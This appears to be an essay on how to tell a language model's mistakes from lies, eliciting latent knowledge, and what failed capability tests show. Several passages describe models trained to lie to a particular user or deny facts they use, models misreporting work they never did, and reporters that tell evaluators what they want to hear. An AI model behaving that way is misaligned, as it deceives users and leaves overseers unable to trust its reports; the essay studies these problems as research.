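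A wrong answer can be a mistake even when the model's weights settle the right one. Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime and has to answer in one word. It would find the factors if it could write 200 tokens, but in this run it never computes one, so its "yes" is a mistake. The answer would be a lie only if the model had represented 391 as composite during that run and had said "yes" for some reason other than failing to work out the answer, such as having learned that a certain user rewards it for saying so.

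We could test whether the model was mistaken or lying by giving it more room for working while leaving its incentives alone. A mistaken model should improve, while one that was lying has no reason to change its answer. Then we could restore the original limit and remove the incentive to say "prime". If the answer becomes correct, the model could probably have worked it out within that limit before. The experiment isn't conclusive, because changing the incentives might also change how the model uses its available computation.

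The models that Mallen and colleagues trained to give Bob false sums come close to lying, since their activations usually still tracked the right answers. It is less clear whether they were trying to deceive Bob or just following a learned rule about his name. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a related experiment from 2025, in which Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. A mathematical version would be a model that tells one user that 391 is prime but divides it by 17 whenever this helps with another task. Dividing by 17 in this way would be good evidence that the model's false claim was not an honest mistake.

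We can't detect lies by defining belief in terms of answers. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a model believes p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

If our model gives 0.56 to assenting that 391 is prime, 0.24 to dissenting and 0.2 to evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. A model that knew 391 was composite and lied about it could give the same probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only "revealed belief" and won't work for models that have learned to lie.

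Some dishonesty about mathematics concerns the work rather than the result. Suppose the model says, "I divided 391 by every prime up to 19 and found no factors," but it never did the divisions. Its claim to have done them is an ordinary claim about what happened, which could have been true or false. We can therefore ask whether the model misrepresented its work without first deciding whether it knew that 391 was composite.

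### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how we could train an AI system to report things it knows but we can't see. They imagine a system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would also look good if someone stole the diamond and tampered with the camera. If the system correctly predicts that misleading footage, it seems to know about the tampering.

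Christiano and colleagues explain how the obvious approach could go wrong. That approach is to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions, on cases where people are sure of the answers. The reporter could turn out to be a direct translator, which puts the system's own picture of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in training, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one, the direct translator. When a theft leaves no visible trace, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

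Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest knowledge, though they don't define it. Roughly, a system knows about a fact Z if part of its computation reliably tracks Z, this tracking helps it predict well, and different predictions would have been better if Z had been different. The last condition can't be applied to "391 is composite", which couldn't have been different. As with probes, we would need to replace 391 with other numbers and check whether the computation changed in the right way. The criteria are meant for facts about real-world objects rather than arithmetic.

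But consequences that a system hasn't computed matter for diamonds too. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the system records what is at each point in space but has no separate record of where the diamond is. Before the direct translator goes through the points to find the diamond, the system's information already entails that it is in a robber's bag, but nothing in the system represents this in those terms. Christiano and colleagues still want the reporter to tell us, so a strict fine-grained standard leaves out too much for this purpose. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies translation between the AI's model of the world and ours as the core difficulty.

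The coarse-grained standard counts too much as knowledge. Suppose the vault opens for anyone who enters the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, and the system can see the number. Its information entails the code, but we shouldn't expect it to report the code if it hasn't factored the number. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about encrypted messages, which might defeat both an honest reporter and a human simulator. They also require a solution to run in about the same time as the original system, so in effect the reporter only has to tell us what it can work out with little extra computation from what the system has already computed. If the system predicts that a robber will enter the right code, some part of its computation must reflect the code or how the robber got it, and we can reasonably ask about that.

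Even with a budget, the boundary of what the system knows is vague. Christiano and colleagues point out that translation may take more and more work as the system's picture of the world becomes more detailed. At some point it becomes unclear whether the reporter is revealing the system's knowledge or making its own discoveries. Powerful probes raise the same difficulty.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers can check its answers about the measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining, because nobody recorded that. Friedl and colleagues count the system as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, including those about sunshine. They prove that no training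 method based only on feedback about the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The training might instead produce a system that gives whatever answers the evaluators would judge true.

Their theorem leaves out the case that matters most here, in which one system might know more than another because it is better at mathematics or has more computing power. They mention this possibility but set it aside by assuming that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and so has already computed all the consequences of that model. A real system can fail to report that 391 is composite because it is dishonest, because it is imitating its evaluators, or because it hasn't done the division. More computing time would be the right remedy only in the last case.

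In mathematics, evaluators can also sometimes verify answers they couldn't have found themselves. They may be unable to factor a 600-digit number, but if a system gives two factors along with its answer, they can easily multiply them to check. This doesn't help with conjectures that nobody has proved, and correct feedback on the questions evaluators can check doesn't guarantee honest answers to the others.

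*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, on a range from poor to good, in the hope that the model will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. This might get the model to give an answer it has already worked out, but it can't by itself supply one that takes more computation than the model is allowed.

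### What a failed test shows

When a model fails a test, we learn that it didn't produce the answer with that prompt and budget. Whether this matters depends on why we ran the test.

A hospital that wants a model to check drug doses needs a strict standard that requires reliable answers under ordinary conditions. If the model gets the arithmetic wrong with the prompts that nurses actually use, the hospital has good reason to reject it, even if an expert could get the right answer with a better prompt.

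Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break a certain kind of encryption. A failure with one prompt gives little reassurance, because an attacker can try thousands of prompts and spend far more on computing. The government should therefore ask what the model could do with any prompt and budget within an attacker's reach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives another reason for caution, since it takes earlier research to suggest that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. A test with a small budget is limited in the same way as some proofs about secure communication. Halpern and Pucella explain that these proofs commonly assume an eavesdropper can open an encrypted message with the right key but can't break the encryption. Such a proof doesn't cover an eavesdropper who can break it, and the test doesn't cover an attacker with a larger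 budget.

The government could make the opposite mistake by crediting the model with knowledge supplied in the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that 17 divides 391, a correct answer is little evidence that the model can find factors. And as we saw with pass@k, a correct answer among thousands of attempts may be luck. The government should count a lucky success if an attacker could recognise and use it, but then the danger comes from the model together with the attacker's way of checking answers.

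Halpern and Pucella offer a useful way to think about the effect of a larger budget. Suppose an agent wants to know which of 389, 391 and 397 are prime. It starts with eight worlds, one for each combination of answers, although only one is possible. It then applies a test that can rule out more worlds when given more resources. Dividing the numbers by 2, 3, 5 and 7 rules out none. Dividing 391 by 17 rules out the four worlds in which 391 is prime. Once the agent has tried every prime up to 19 on all three numbers, only the world in which 389 and 397 are prime and 391 is composite remains.

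An evaluator could likewise report how a model's accuracy changes with its budget, instead of giving one verdict. If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, the failures are weak evidence about what the model could do with a larger one. If accuracy stays flat across a wide range of prompts and budgets, the failures are much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Is a model at fault for missing a consequence?

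We criticise people for contradicting themselves, and Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the same standards apply to language models. In their terms, something is irrational if it fails to meet standards of rationality that apply to it, like a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. Something is "arational" if no such standards apply to it, like a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on how a model was trained. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the job of helping it do so, and a false picture of the world would do that job if it improved the predictions. They therefore conclude that these models are generally arational and don't have beliefs. But if developers train a model further to be truthful, its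 states can acquire the job of being true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so such a model ought to avoid them.

Even then, it is hard to tell whether a contradiction is a failure of rationality. Models learn from text that is full of contradictions. For example, some writers say 0.999… equals 1 and others say it is smaller. A model that gives both answers may be untruthful but still good at its original task of modelling the text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber's group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was, which they take as some evidence that the norms affect models. I don't find this very persuasive, since a model that was only copying the text would track its incoherence too.

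The argument from truth, if we accept it, supports a ban on contradictions but not a duty to believe every consequence of what you believe. Suppose one model believes that 17 times 23 is 391 but says it doesn't know whether 391 is composite. It has missed an easy consequence, but none of its beliefs is false. If another model believes the product and also believes that 391 is prime, at least one of its beliefs must be false.

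Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a truthful model's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The theorem uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between your degrees of belief and the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, so lower scores are better. Joyce proved that if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys those laws and would score better whatever the world is like.

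This reasoning is far too demanding when applied to arithmetic. Suppose our model believes to degree 0.7 that 391 is prime and to degree 0.3 that it is composite. Its score is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98. Degrees of 0 and 1 would score 0 in every possible case, since 391 is composite in all of them. By the same reasoning, every mathematician who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture is at fault. Complete certainty in the right answer would score better in every possible case, but nobody knows which answer is right. The theorem shows that better degrees of belief exist, but it would be unreasonable to blame anyone for lacking them when there is no known way to find out what they are.

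A set of beliefs can be defective without the reasoner who holds them being at fault. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms of Frege's system led to a contradiction. Frege had worked on the system for years without noticing. His beliefs had been defective all along, but it would be harsh to call him irrational for missing what nobody else had noticed. He would have been irrational if he had understood Russell's letter and gone on believing all the axioms.

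For a language model, the comparable question is whether it could have found the consequence with the computation available, and whether it had reason to look. If 17 × 23 = 391 is already in the conversation and the model has room to write out its reasoning, we can fairly fault it for calling 391 prime. If it must answer in one token and no factor has been given, the mistake is easier to excuse, though the model could still be at fault for sounding certain. If finding a contradiction in the model's beliefs would take a year of computing, we should correct those beliefs when we find it, without concluding that the model reasoned badly.
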